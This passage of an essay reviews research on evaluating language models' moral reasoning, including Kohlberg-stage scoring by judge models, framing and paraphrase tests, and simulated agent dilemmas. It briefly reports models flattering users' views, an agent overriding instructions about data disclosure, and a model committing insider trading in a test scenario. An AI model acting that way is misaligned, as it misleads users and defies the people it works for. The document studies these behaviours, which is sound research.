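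Kasat and colleagues argue that if models had really developed moral reasoning, the models' stages would be spread out as people's are, rise with scale, and shift from one dilemma to the next, and their choices would fit their reasons. Since the models show none of these patterns, the researchers infer that post-training has taught them to imitate moral reasoning they haven't developed, which the researchers call moral ventriloquism.

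They still call this a hypothesis, since establishing it would take evidence from inside the models. They also acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what post-training rewards. They note that the judges went through the same kind of training as the models they judged, and they recommend checking the scores against human annotators.

The models may have memorized much of what they say about famous cases. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) found that all six models recognized the Heinz dilemma and mentioned its origins in Kohlberg's work before answering.

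### How far from which people

Kasat and colleagues compare the models with a typical human distribution in which half of all answers are at Stage 4. They attribute their reference figures to the moral development literature in general and to the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment recorded people's choices but did not assign participants to Kohlberg stages.

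The round numbers for humans are roughly what one would expect from interviews with adults, except at the highest stages. They put 5 percent of human answers at Stage 6, although Kohlberg removed that stage from standard scoring. They may also overstate Stage 5 reasoning, since *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* shows little of it even among young men from relatively privileged backgrounds. On the DIT, however, ordinary adults give about 40 percent of their ranking weight to postconventional considerations. So although the models' distribution looks like the reverse of the human one in interviews, it looks like that of well-read people on the DIT.

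To express the difference between the models and people in one number, Kasat and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. For each stage, let p be the models' share of answers, q the human share and m the average of the two. The stage then contributes

½ [p log₂(p/m) + q log₂(q/m)]

and the divergence is the sum over all six stages. At Stage 4, for example, p is 0.10, q is 0.50 and m is 0.30, so the contribution is ½ (−0.158 + 0.368) = 0.105.

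| Stage | Models | People | Average | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.031 |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 9% | 0.031 |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 55% | 15% | 35% | 0.088 |
| 6 | 31% | 5% | 18% | 0.075 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.355 |

The result is about 0.36 bits. Some software reports the square root instead, about 0.60. Kasat and colleagues give a mean of 0.71.

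This is not necessarily an error, because Kasat and colleagues averaged the divergences of the 13 models, whereas the table pools all the answers first. The pooled answers can't be further from the human distribution than the models are on average, and they may be closer. If one model gave only Stage 5 answers and another only Stage 6, each would be further from the human distribution than their pooled answers. But Kasat and colleagues also report two ranges that cannot both be right. One figure puts the models between about 0.20 and 0.76, and another puts them all above 0.60.

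The higher range fits a chart in the paper's appendix, which shows 11 of the 13 models answering only at Stages 5 and 6. A model that did so would be at least 0.61 bits from this human baseline. The other two models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, each have about 11 percent of their answers at Stage 4. If the chart is right, about 98 percent of all the answers would be postconventional, not 86 percent. The model averages also fit the chart better, since their mean is 5.38, while the distribution in the table has a mean of 5.12. Perhaps the table covers all the answers and the chart only some of them.

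The paper's entropy figure, which measures how widely answers spread over the stages, also does not match the table. The distribution in the table has an entropy of about 1.55 bits, but Kasat and colleagues report a mean of 1.82 for the models. Pooling does not easily explain this difference, because a pooled set of answers is at least as spread out as its parts are on average. If the models contributed equal numbers of answers, their mean entropy should be no higher than 1.55.

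The basic finding still holds, because the models are far from the Stage 4 average on any of these figures. But that distance cannot distinguish mature moral reasoning from an imitation of it, since a mature reasoner would also be expected to miss the Stage 4 average. Suppose that 13 judges on a constitutional court took the same test. Most of their answers would probably be about rights and the limits of law, and they would be nearly as far from the human average as the models are, but nobody would conclude that they were only imitating moral reasoning.

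It was clear without a test that the judges were once at Stage 4 and the models never were, though Kasat and colleagues would presumably cite this difference in reply. Their abstract defines ventriloquism as mature rhetoric without the underlying "developmental trajectory", which restates the difference. Their discussion defines it as mature rhetoric without the underlying "cognitive architecture", which is a more interesting claim. The two definitions are not equivalent, because Davidson's Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person formed by chance, would have the architecture but not the trajectory. The distribution of stages is not evidence about whether a model has either one.

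### The same stage on every dilemma

Kasat and colleagues consider the models' consistency almost robotic. They report intraclass correlations above 0.90 for every model, and say that correlations for humans are typically well below 0.60. In their view, a system that responds identically to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

The models gave different answers that the judges put at the same stage. A stage is a very coarse summary, so answers about different issues can share one. For example, one answer might argue that a patient has a right to know her diagnosis and another that Heinz's wife has a right to live, and both would be at Stage 5.

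The models' choices are better evidence of whether their answers depended on the problem, and these varied a great deal. In Kasat and colleagues' charts, the models almost always break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and almost always follow it in the doctor dilemma, with Heinz and the lifeboat in between. Kasat and colleagues also remark that the nature of the dilemma drives the choice. This pattern rules out a fixed response given regardless of the question, though memorized verdicts could still explain it.

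Kohlberg's theory predicts this consistency, because it treats each stage as a structured whole. Crain thinks people are consistent enough to support the theory even though they give only two-thirds of their answers at one stage, so it would be odd to treat a figure closer to 100 percent as proof that there is no structure.

The models may not be that consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.56 with no answers below Stage 5, so 56 percent of its answers were at Stage 6 and 44 percent at Stage 5. It kept to one stage less often than Kohlberg's subjects did, though it never moved beyond the neighbouring stage. If the difference between Stages 5 and 6 is real, Claude is no more rigid than a person. If it isn't, Claude was at the same stage every time, but so was nearly every other model, and the test can't tell them apart.

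The correlations are also hard to interpret. An intraclass correlation is high when scores differ much more between the things measured than within them. Kasat and colleagues describe a calculation that treats the models as the things measured and the dilemmas as raters. This yields one correlation for the whole group, but they report one for every model. According to the appendix, Qwen3-32B's answers were all at Stage 5, so there is no variation from which to calculate its correlation. A caption in the appendix also describes DeepSeek V3.1's correlation as notably low.

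Still, consistency is also poor evidence of competence. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind by having it argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels and rewarding the arguments it judged better in pairwise contests. The model became more decisive, and its choices depended less on the order of the options. But it remained prone to flattering the user's views and to being swayed by how a case was framed. They conclude that training can make a model's choices consistent across option orders without improving its moral judgment.

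The DIT results suggest a better way to use consistency, which is to compare it across tests. Tanmay and colleagues' models varied a lot from one dilemma to another when they ranked other people's considerations, whereas Kasat and colleagues' models hardly varied in stage when they wrote their own. We would expect this if models talk about morality in a uniform way that hides uneven preferences. The contrast may also come from differences between the tests, or from Tanmay and colleagues' models being older. Giving both tests to the same models, with the same dilemmas, would help decide between these explanations and would cost little money.

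### What a low-stage choice would be

Kasat and colleagues consider moral decoupling the most direct result. If a model gives an argument based on universal rights and then makes a choice that only fear of punishment could justify, the argument evidently did not produce the choice.

Finding such cases requires knowing which choices are low-stage. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so under his theory there are mostly no low-stage choices. Kasat and colleagues therefore need a rule for classifying choices, and their charts count rule-breaking as the principled choice, expected of someone at Stages 5 and 6.

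This coding gives strange results. In the doctor dilemma, the models almost always followed the rule, which presumably means they told the patient the truth. Respect for her right to decide about her own life is a good postconventional reason to do so, but the coding would count that reason as a mismatch with the choice. In the promise dilemma, the models almost always broke the rule. The coding counts that as principled, although a Stage 2 reasoner would also break a promise once it became inconvenient.

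Neuman and colleagues' lifeboat dilemma shows that models can give similar reasons for different choices without being incoherent. They asked six models which of several people to leave behind. Most weighed what each person could contribute to the group's survival, but two models left the grandmother, three left the artist and one left the sailor. All six answers could rightly receive the same stage score, because the models disagreed about who would be useful in a lifeboat.

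The objection is weaker at Stage 6, where Kohlberg thought the reasoning largely settles the choice. If a model considered the dilemma from everyone's position and still concluded that Heinz should let his wife die, that conclusion would need explaining. But this applies only to one stage and to a dilemma in which Kohlberg thought the impartial answer was clear, so it would not support a general rule that principled people break rules.

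Some of the mismatches may well be real. For example, a model might write that life always outweighs property, give no opposing reason, and then advise Heinz not to steal the drug. A reader can recognize this as incoherent by checking whether the stated reasons support the choice, without assigning any stages. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar check for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding response conflicts with the correct action. Readers cannot tell from the current scores how many mismatches are real and how many come from the coding.

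### Judges that hear Stage 6

The three judge models put nearly a third of the answers at Stage 6, basing each score on a single written answer. Kohlberg gave up scoring this stage even with interviewers who could ask follow-up questions.

Merging the two highest stages, as the standard manual does, leaves the 86 percent figure unchanged but removes most of the finer results, which are differences in how often models reached Stage 6 instead of Stage 5. Based on the appendix figures, 11 of the 13 models would then score exactly 5, and the other two would score 4.89. This would nearly eliminate the advantage of larger models, as well as the advantage that Kasat and colleagues found for large models with extra training in reasoning over other large models.

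Stage 5 is hard to score from a single answer because people at Stage 4 also talk about rights. A scorer has to find out whether the speaker is working out what any society ought to value, for example by arguing that property has little meaning without life. A human interviewer would ask a follow-up question, but a judge model has to guess, and a fluent paragraph about dignity and rights may lead it to guess the higher stage.

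*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) counts most modern moral philosophies as postconventional because they rest on shareable ideals that are open to debate. Chatbots learn to present several ethical theories, weigh them and invite discussion. An answer in that format is close to postconventional by definition, whatever produced it.

Kasat and colleagues reply that their three judges agreed. The judges' average scores were close, at 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, but judges can have the same average and disagree about every answer. If one judge scores two answers 5 and 6, and another scores them 6 and 5, both average 5.5. Showing agreement would require comparing the judges' scores answer by answer. Even close agreement might only mean that similar training had taught the judges to like the same prose.

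They also argue that inflated scores could not explain the consistency across dilemmas. But if the judges gave every polished answer a 5 or a 6, the scores would be much the same on every dilemma, as the reported scores are.

The researchers report that answers with denser meaning and more complex sentences tended to score higher, which would suggest that the judges responded to writing style. But a table of correlations in the appendix shows no significant link between sentence complexity and stage.

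To test the judges, researchers could take human interviews that trained scorers have put at Stage 4 and have someone rewrite them in the style of a chatbot without changing the reasons. For example, "If everybody stole, there'd be chaos" might become "A stable legal order is a precondition of social cooperation, and individual exceptions would erode it." If the judges moved the rewritten interviews up to Stage 5, they would be scoring the style. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, with chatbot answers rewritten in everyday speech.

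### Where the mature language comes from

To show that post-training produces mature moral language, Kasat and colleagues need models whose post-training rewarded it less. They use Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial control because its developers trained it mainly for programming. They report that it has a sparser moral vocabulary and lower stage scores than comparable general models.

Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, may use a sparser vocabulary, but its average stage score was 5.33. Qwen3-32B, the general model closest to it in family and size, averaged 5.00, the lowest of all 13 models. The programming model also scored higher than GPT-4o and the same as DeepSeek R1. Across all the models, the type of training had no significant effect of its own on stage. These results don't fit the idea that moral post-training pushed answers up to Stages 5 and 6, because the model with less of it should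 then have scored lower.

A better control would have had no post-training. Every model in the study had some, so the scores could equally come from the moral philosophy in the pretraining text. The GPT-3 model that Tanmay and colleagues tested was closer to such a control, but it could hardly follow the instructions, so its score is weak evidence about its moral reasoning. Researchers could give a model with only pretraining the opening of an interview and let it continue the text. It might reply like a philosopher in one continuation and like a schoolboy in the next. That would suggest that models learn all these ways of replying in pretraining, and that post-training selects one of them.

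Kasat and colleagues suspect that training can produce moral ventriloquism, and the most direct evidence that it can comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. Their judge rated the quality of arguments much as human annotators did, and the model they trained took on the kind of language that the judge rewarded. Because this was an experiment, it shows that the reward caused the change in language. Moral ventriloquism is therefore a realistic outcome of training. The experiment does not show that ordinary chatbots only imitate moral language, since a reward for good arguments might also improve some of the reasoning behind them.

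Ministral 8B averaged 5.17, and GPT-4o, a much larger and generally far more capable model, averaged 5.22. Kasat and colleagues mention this result mainly to show that scale matters little, but it is also their best evidence that the stage scores don't reflect how models reason. In people, moral stages seem to depend on earlier progress in logical and social thought, so a person who often loses track of an argument should not be at Stage 5. If the scores reflected how models reason, one would expect the small model to score clearly lower.

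The scores may reflect real understanding, since the six dilemmas may be easy enough for even a weak reasoner to understand why a life matters more than a shopkeeper's profit. The scores can't rule this out, because they are the same whether the small model understands the reason or has only learned that it belongs in an answer about Heinz. Changing the familiar story should show the difference. If the drug no longer works, or the wife has refused it, a model that understands the reason should stop recommending the theft.

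## Tests that change the case and watch the verdict

Researchers write several versions of a story and compare a model's verdicts. If a model recommends that Heinz steal the drug, it should change its advice when the drug no longer works, but not when the druggist is named Omar. A single answer to the original story can't show whether the model would get both cases right.

The tests need both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't. A model that always advises against theft would pass a test that changed only Omar's name, and a model that changes its verdict at every new detail would pass a test that added only the news about the drug.

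### What a copy would get wrong

Haas and colleagues argued for such tests in *Nature* in February 2026. Their "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. The usual tests cannot settle whether a model is doing this, because its training data included those tests and experts' comments on them.

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want new questions that expose a system that is good at guessing what people want to hear. They would put each scenario to a model in several wordings and formats, because researchers have seen models give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. They would also add and remove details, some morally relevant and some not.

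In their teaching slides *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb use a pair of cases to show how a question can expose mimicry. A man is infertile, and his father offers to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. Either way, the child will be the husband's half-sibling. A model that has learned to condemn anything that sounds like incest will object equally to both, while one that responds to the deceit should rate the first much worse.

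These tests are better at revealing mimicry than at confirming competence. If changing the druggist's name changes the verdict, the model is responding to an irrelevant detail. But a model that passes this test might still respond to some other irrelevant detail, and Block's imaginary table of stored conversations would pass every test its programmers had thought of. A model's successes are stronger evidence of competence when the changes are varied and hard to anticipate.

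### Finding the facts that matter

Published moral dilemmas mostly leave out irrelevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens when a story includes them. They asked six models and a group of lay people which features of a story were morally relevant, how much each mattered and why, what to conclude, and what else they would need to know. Several hundred other people then compared pairs of answers.

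On 12 stories from earlier research, no model did worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o was the best at finding the relevant features. Judging by the ratings, its answer would beat the human answer about 58 percent of the time.

Kilov and colleagues then prepared 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would now find the relevant features better than a person only about 41 percent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45 percent and DeepSeek's model 47 percent. The other three models, including GPT-4o, which had helped rewrite the stories, did about as well as people. No model was significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features it had found, or at drawing a conclusion from them.

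This fits Aristotle's worry that someone can argue well about a case without being able to see what matters in it. But the new stories were unfamiliar and plainer as well as more cluttered, so the clutter may not be what hurt the models' performance. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the models, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

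They also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, and the raters liked these no better than the lay people's. Philosophers may be no better at noticing what matters, or the raters may have been unable to recognize a better answer. If the raters couldn't recognize one, their preferences between models and people are weaker evidence of moral skill.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked at choices instead in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They put a short emotional story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before an unrelated moral question. When the right action was clear, an unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. For GPT-4.1, a much larger model, many of the effects were not statistically significant. Across the models, unpleasant stories reduced right choices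 by at most about 10 points more than neutral ones did, so some of the shift came from adding any text at all.

Newer models do better at finding the relevant facts. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2026 list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models saw each case alone and also with emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Software scored how similar in meaning a model's lists for the same case were, with 1 as the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while their lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but had much less effect on what they were about.

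An average can hide a crucial omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and with added noise it finds nine of them again, at a similarity of 0.9 each. It misses the tenth, that the patient has refused treatment, and the closest item on the new list scores 0.5. The average is (9 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.86, as good as the best models' scores. The test also checks only the list, and a model can list a refusal without letting it affect the verdict.

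### When the label decides

Some models' verdicts depend on details that nobody would list as moral reasons. Takemoto gave language models dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine experiment, about which group a self-driving car should spare, and found that they broadly shared human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the work in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found that some of these preferences came from the experiment's design.

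Takemoto's program did not distribute the groups evenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In about 75 percent of the dilemmas that set a larger group against a smaller one, Case 1 saved the larger group. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have seemed to favor saving more lives. It would also have seemed to favor pets over people, since Case 1 also saved the pets about 75 percent of the time.

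Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and tried 16 versions of the prompt. The versions swapped the order of the cases, relabelled them "(A)" and "(B)", or changed a separator between sections. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. Oh and Demberg concluded that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas.

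That conclusion is too strong for this model. A model that guessed at random would give sixteen identical answers in a row in about 0.003 percent of dilemmas. A model that changed its answers as often as Llama did, but in randomly chosen dilemmas, would do so in only about 2.4 percent. So Llama's changed answers must have been concentrated in some dilemmas and rare in others.

Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the two groups differed in one respect, and counted how often three versions of the prompt did not all produce the same answer. Guessing would produce a mismatch 75 percent of the time.

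| What differs between the groups | Mismatches, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| People or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

The model's answers were fairly consistent when the choice was between people and pets or between more and fewer lives, but close to guessing when it was between men and women. A fair-minded person would have no reason to save a man rather than a woman, and if forced to choose might well take whichever option came first. So we would expect some of this instability from a model that responds to morally relevant facts. The smaller models' answers are harder to defend. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave mismatched answers about people and pets 88 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

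A related gap appears when researchers compare models' stated values with the models' judgments of particular cases. Nunes and colleagues raised the issue in the title of their 2024 paper, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and reports that models' stated values do not predict their judgments. But if changing a label can alter a judgment, a mismatch with the model's stated values may come from instability as much as from hypocrisy.

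### Three jobs for an agent

Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans tested relevant and irrelevant changes together for *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, into three simulated jobs. Each job ends in a choice between two options that they consider morally defensible:

- **Chemical spill.** The agent monitors an industrial site where a leak is developing. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval.
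- **Smart-home upsell.** The agent works in technical support and is supposed to recommend a better plan to customers who need one. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.
- **Fintech transparency.** A prospective customer asks a financial company's agent what it does with personal data. The agent knows, but has instructions to link to the online policy instead.

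Each scenario has five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes, making 25 versions. The spill, for example, grows from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a school. Each model received every version 100 times.

Further versions resolved the dilemma. In one, the manager permits the agent to intervene, so everyone involved favours the same option. These versions have a right answer, while the others test only whether the model's behaviour follows a consistent pattern.

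Libert and colleagues score that pattern on four conditions. In the formulas, p is the share of runs in which the model takes a given action (such as intervening) under one paraphrase, and r is the average of p over the five paraphrases at one level of stakes.

| Condition | Score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | S = 1 − √(average of b / 0.30) | Paraphrases lead to different choices |
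| Monotonicity | M = N / (T − E) | The rate goes up and then down as the stakes rise |
| Decisiveness | D = 1 − 4 × average of r(1 − r) | The model acts about half the time |
| Pareto viability | P = 2c − 1 | The model picks an option that everyone rejects |

Stability depends on b, the variation between paraphrases at one level of stakes after subtracting sampling noise:

b = Σ(p − r)² / 4 − r(1 − r) / 100

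A negative b counts as 0. The 0.30 in the score is the largest possible variance of five rates. The average covers the five levels of stakes.

Suppose a model intervenes in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of runs under the five paraphrases. The average rate is 0.70, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.10. Dividing by 4 gives 0.025, and subtracting the sampling noise of 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.0021 leaves b = 0.0229. If the model does the same at every level of stakes, S = 1 − √(0.0229 / 0.30), or about 0.72.

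For monotonicity, N is the difference between the rates at the lowest and highest stakes, and T adds up all the changes along the way. Rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 give N = 0.6 and T = 1.0, because the last step goes back up. E is the amount by which chance alone would make T exceed N:

E = √(2/π) × [Σ√(vⱼ + vⱼ₊₁) − √(v₁ + v₅)], where v = r(1 − r) / 500

Here E is about 0.06, so M is 0.6 / 0.94, or about 0.64. If the reversals are no larger than chance would produce, M is 1.

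In the formula for P, c is the share of correct choices in the resolved versions, so guessing scores 0. The overall score, C, is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as 0. A model that completely fails any one condition therefore gets an overall score of 0.

| Model | Spill | Fintech | Upsell | Average C | Largest shift from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
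| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

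At one level of stakes, the choice of paraphrase changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points, even though the two versions didn't differ in any morally important way. This is strong evidence that the model had no settled policy for that situation.

But the 99 points come from the most extreme pair of paraphrases. A model could get the same figure by acting consistently under 24 of the 25 versions and doing the opposite under one. Its stability score would be about 0.64, which is poor but far from 0. More worryingly, eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points somewhere.

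The models also responded to the stakes, mostly in an orderly way. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario had a monotonicity score below 0.9. That count overstates their sensitivity, because a model whose answers don't change with the stakes also scores 1. But in the spill scenario, every model that wasn't already intervening almost every time intervened more often as the danger grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer in 96 percent of runs when it cost very little, and in 2 percent when it cost half of a monthly pension. Five rates in random order would rise or fall steadily only about 1.7 percent of the time.

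A high overall score is not clear evidence of competence either. Several models did what the engineer asked however high the stakes were. They also chose correctly once the dilemma was resolved, but following the engineer might have been enough for that. GPT-5.4, which has the lowest average, made the right choice every time in the resolved versions of the fintech scenario. Claude did much worse there, insisting on giving the customer the details even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

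Decisiveness is the most debatable condition. If both options are defensible, choosing each half the time may not be a moral failing, though it would make an agent hard to rely on. Haas and colleagues even think a model with many users should be able to accommodate several sets of moral commitments.

In a supplementary experiment, Libert and colleagues reworded a published scenario about insider trading. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 88.7 percent of runs with one company name and in none with some others. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not break it in any of 27,000 runs with altered wording. These three models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this scenario. Libert and colleagues wrote new scenarios partly because results from the old one could not show which explanation was right.

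### Which wrong is worse

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models' choices are transitive, meaning that they fit a ranking. If a model rates lying as worse than stealing, stealing as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than lying, its choices aren't transitive, because no ranking of the three can explain them. Wasson and colleagues reasoned that a model can't be weighing moral values if its choices fit no ranking of them.

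Wasson and colleagues used short descriptions of violations of seven principles, such as care for people's physical well-being, fairness and loyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, a model had to say which violation was worse. Five models judged six sets of pairs at different levels of severity, each in two orders, which makes 60 sets of choices. The researchers read off the probability the model gave each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

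In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. In only 8 did the model also give every preferred answer a probability of at least 90 percent. Wasson and colleagues also tried a looser idea, that a model draws on several rankings and uses a different one from time to time, but only 13 sets fitted that. (If a model always puts lying above stealing and stealing above disloyalty, every ranking it draws on must put lying above disloyalty, so it can't choose between those two at random.)

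Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about 0.24 percent of the time, so 60 percent is far above chance. Some of that consistency may have nothing to do with morality, though. If the pairs always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and the reverse ranking when the order is reversed. Something like this happened with Grok, which almost completely reversed its ranking in one set.

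Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles trading places, but others were larger. Physical harm, which came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, fell to last place in four of the rankings from the reversed order.

### How steady people are

People don't always give the same verdict either. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme had a guaranteed outcome, and 72 percent chose it when told it would save 200 people. Only 22 percent of another group chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. The formula from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gives people a stability score of about 0.5 across these two descriptions.

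That example is famous because the effect is so large, so it doesn't represent people in general, just as the 99 points don't represent Claude. Wasson and colleagues note that scenario order and question wording also shift people's moral judgments, and that it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in models.

In the 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues, lay people judged the same cluttered stories as the models and beat three of the six models at finding the morally relevant details. People's choices were also transitive in an earlier study that used the same kind of moral trade-offs as Wasson and colleagues. This favours people, but researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices and have to allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, so a preference of 51 to 49 in the wrong direction could make a set fail.

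Oh and Demberg also cite a study of survey questions in which models changed their answers in response to typos and scrambled letters, which people are known to tolerate. People's and models' answers may therefore be sensitive to different changes. Unlike a typo, a description in terms of deaths instead of survivors at least draws attention to something that matters.

Nobody has run the agent scenarios on people, though it would not be hard. Researchers could give each of the 25 versions of the chemical spill to 100 people and calculate the same stability score. Without that comparison, we know the models are unstable, but not whether they are less stable than the people who would otherwise do these jobs.

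### Noisy competence or none

Libert and colleagues describe two possibilities for models. Either a model has an underlying policy, which the wording distorts, or it has no such policy and there is only the dependence on wording. The first is much like a bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram in either direction. It still measures weight, so it will often be wrong about which of two similar people is heavier, but hardly ever about an adult and a child. The second is much like a scale that shows random numbers, which will be wrong about both pairs equally often.

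Oh and Demberg regard their data as compatible with both explanations. Some of their other results favour the view that models, at least larger ones, can judge moral cases but do so with a consistent bias. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when choosing between people and pets, and least consistent when choosing between men and women. Accuracy was also high across different prompts when the choice was between killing people and sparing them. But the model could be consistent about people and pets because that comparison is common in writing and the verdict is familiar.

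A better test would use unfamiliar cases and vary how much better one option is than the other. Suppose two models each change their verdicts on 25 percent of paraphrases. The first does so on 2 percent when one option is clearly better and 48 percent when the options are close, and the second does so on 25 percent in both kinds of case. The first model is competent but noisy, while the second shows no sign of competence. Human judges would have to agree beforehand on which cases are close, and the clear cases should include some in which the familiar verdict is wrong.

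Averaging could also help, but the averages are easy to misread. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, as in most people's rankings. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact because Gemini's averages, for example, fitted a mixture of rankings although none of its individual sets did.

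They are right that the average doesn't describe any actual choice. But averaging over both orders also cancels a preference for the first option, and pure noise would not leave four models with almost the same ranking. Human raters also judged the descriptions of physical harm to be more severe than those of disloyalty, so the models may have been responding to severity, which is still morally relevant, rather than to the principles.

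Researchers could test whether a model has a general policy by inferring its ranking of the principles from half of the paraphrases, then using that ranking to predict its verdicts on the other half and on new stories about the same principles. If the model had a general policy, the ranking would predict both. If it predicted the verdicts on the paraphrases but not on the new stories, the model would have only stable habits about particular stories.

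Letting models reason before they answer may matter too. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read their probabilities, and Oh and Demberg asked for one-word answers. RIET Lab, which gave twelve frontier models a small benchmark on applying moral principles, attributes a large share of their low scores to the output format and the framing of the task. If reasoning first made models' verdicts steadier across paraphrases, and the verdicts still changed when the moral facts did, then their quick answers would have understated their competence. But if the verdicts also changed less when the moral facts changed, reasoning would only have made the models less responsive to changes of any kind.

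## Whether the stated reasons are sound and decide the verdict

When a model reasons before it answers, whether its reasons are sound is a separate question from whether they produced the verdict. A lawyer may argue brilliantly for a client she took on for the fee, and a juror may honestly report a terrible reason for his vote. If a model tells Heinz to steal the drug because a life matters more than a profit, the reason is sound, but the model may have picked that advice because it came first in a list of options.

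### Marking moral reasoning

For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with a background in moral philosophy to write marking schemes for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked with care. In others, an AI agent must decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each scheme lists at least 20 things a good answer should include or avoid, with weights from −3 to +3.

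An answer earns the weight of each desirable point it includes and each undesirable point it avoids, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a scheme has three desirable points, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and one undesirable point with a weight of −2. An answer that misses only the desirable point worth 2 earns 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 of the 8 available, or 75 percent. A language model marks the answers. Its agreement with human experts was about 76 on a scale that runs to 100 for the group of answers where agreement was lowest.

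Chiu and colleagues concluded that moral reasoning is lacking even in leading models, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and science predict how well it does. In a later test, thirteen models scored between 63 and 75 percent.

To check the scoring schemes, Chiu and colleagues had expert philosophers write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. One group averaged 0.53, and another, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The paper's formula gives scores between −1 and 1, which would make these averages about 77 percent on the models' scale, barely ahead of the best model. If the averages are instead plain shares of the available weight, the experts got 53 and 55 percent, behind all thirteen models. The comparison is rough, since the essays were short and covered few dilemmas, but it makes a score of 70 poor evidence that a model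 reasons badly.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

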